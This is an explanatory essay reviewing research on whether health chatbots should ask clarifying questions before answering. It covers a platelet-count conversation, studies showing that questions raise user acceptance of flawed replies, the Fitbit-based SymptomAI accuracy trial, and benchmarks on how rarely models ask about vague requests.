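When a chatbot asks several questions at once, the user may answer only one. In a conversation that Sayres and colleagues print in full, a man asked an early prototype for the normal range of platelets. The chatbot asked for his platelet count, his symptoms, and any conditions or medicines that might affect the count, but didn't give the range. He replied only that his count was 642,000, which is high.

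At each of the next three turns, the chatbot asked three more questions and the man answered one. He did not mention until the third of those turns that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the platelet count. The chatbot called this "a very important piece of information", but it had already asked about medicines in its first reply. If it had asked only that question, it might have learned about the drug three turns earlier.

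The chatbot then misread the order of his results and concluded that his count had risen to 642,000 despite the drug. He had to explain that it had fallen from 642,000 to 425,000. A chatbot can still misinterpret a fact after getting it from the patient.

One conversation can't establish how many questions are too many, but a larger Google study includes a similar exchange. A user typed "Fatigue", and the chatbot replied with a list of questions about how long it had lasted, how bad it was and any other symptoms. The user answered "Headache". After another list of questions, the user said only that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily life. The chatbot then gave a generic list of causes, from anaemia to lack of sleep. The user's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder, but the doctors who reviewed the conversation thought it contained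 too little information to support that diagnosis.

### Satisfaction and correctness

Study 4 measured only what participants thought of the chatbots. The researchers didn't check whether the medical information was correct or follow up on participants' health, and they had told participants not to act on the information. The study also excluded mental health questions.

Google also changed the layout and the AI's behaviour together, so Study 4 can't separate their effects. A cleaner experiment would test one-column and two-column layouts, each with and without clarifying questions. Study 3 can't separate the effects either, because the AI asked questions in both layouts and the study had only 12 participants.

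Satisfaction is an especially poor guide to correctness here, because questions can make people less critical of the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* tested this with 180 people, using everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or choosing a flat. Half of them answered two questions before the chatbot made its recommendations, and the other half got the recommendations immediately. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated at the start.

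| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad replies. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with a mistake in a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. The medical equivalent would be a chatbot that asks whether someone prefers tablets or a liquid and follows that preference, but recommends ibuprofen despite the kidney disease they mentioned at the start.

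These participants weren't making medical decisions, and people may check advice about their own health more carefully. But the participants had a written list of requirements beside the reply, while patients often have nothing to check advice against.

### A larger test of accuracy

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking users questions makes a chatbot's answers more accurate. From June 2025 to April 2026, they randomly assigned Fitbit users to one of five versions of a symptom checker based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. One version behaved much like an ordinary chatbot, two took a standard medical history, and two chose their own questions. Of the last two, one was a variant of the Wayfinding AI and listed possible diagnoses at every turn, while the other listed them only at the end.

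The researchers later asked participants what a healthcare provider had diagnosed. For 517 of them, doctors checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. All four questioning versions were significantly more accurate than the ordinary one, by 27.6% on average. The two versions that chose their own questions listed the right diagnosis in 72.1% of cases, and the two that took a standard history did so in 77.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

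This is much better evidence for asking questions than the satisfaction ratings, and it comes from people with real symptoms. It also suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on the two-column layout, since people used these versions in a phone app. But the questioning versions had instructions to list exactly five diagnoses, while the ordinary version only had to provide a list, so some of its lower accuracy may come from shorter lists. The diagnoses were also self-reported, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's health improved.

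The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. However, the doctors couldn't ask questions of their own, as Breda and Sunshine (2026) acknowledge in Google's summary of the research, also titled *SymptomAI*.

Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, about 65% never completed a conversation. They were unpaid volunteers, so their behaviour may be closer to everyday use than that of Study 4's participants, who had to chat for at least three minutes. But some may never have started a conversation. Breda and colleagues also don't report how many people left each version, so it's unclear whether people are more likely to give up on a chatbot that makes them wait for an answer.

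### Asking first or answering provisionally

The strongest reason to ask first is that a chatbot's first answer rests on the least information. People who leave after reading it leave with the answer most likely to be wrong for them, and even those who stay may give it too much weight. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research on a skin app whose users tended to fixate on the example images it showed them. A short message with only a question is also hard to overlook, unlike the questions in Study 2.

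One reason to give a provisional answer is that people who never reply still get some help. Another is that many questions have the same answer for everyone. The man who wanted the normal platelet range could have had it in one sentence, but he had to answer a question before he learned even that his count was high. A provisional answer also lets people decide whether a better one is worth answering more questions. Study 1 suggests that people will still answer if the reply is short and the questions are easy to find.

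Breda and colleagues tested both approaches in the Fitbit study, and each was more accurate than the ordinary chatbot. They don't report a direct comparison between the two, so the study doesn't show which is better.

The right choice probably depends on what the provisional answer contains. A provisional list of likely causes is riskier than a suggestion to take paracetamol, since someone with a brain bleed might read "tension headache" and close the app. When a user describes symptoms, it seems better to give any emergency warning immediately and ask one or two questions before naming causes. The chatbot should just answer a factual question that has one answer.

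### What current chatbots do by default

Breda and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that none of the major consumer chatbots required more information before listing possible diagnoses. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate", which leaves the model to decide when to ask.

Tests on general questions suggest that models seldom ask for missing details. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed important details from 250 real requests to a commercial assistant, for example reducing a request for a five-point summary of an article to "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. The researchers classified each first reply as either asking or answering, so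 they may have counted some replies that did both as answers. Developers have since released newer models. *Knowing but Not Showing*, which used 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous questions, concludes that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often. The table shows how often it asked when a request was very vague and when it was already complete.

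| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Very vague request | Complete request |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction encouraging questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask almost as often when nothing was missing as when nearly everything was. A company that added such an instruction to a health chatbot could annoy many people who had already said enough, leading to the problems with over-asking described earlier. Training worked far better because it rewarded questions for the information they obtained and for how much they improved the final answer. However, the training and the test both used a simulated user who willingly answered every relevant question, which nine out of ten people in Google's Study 2 didn't do.
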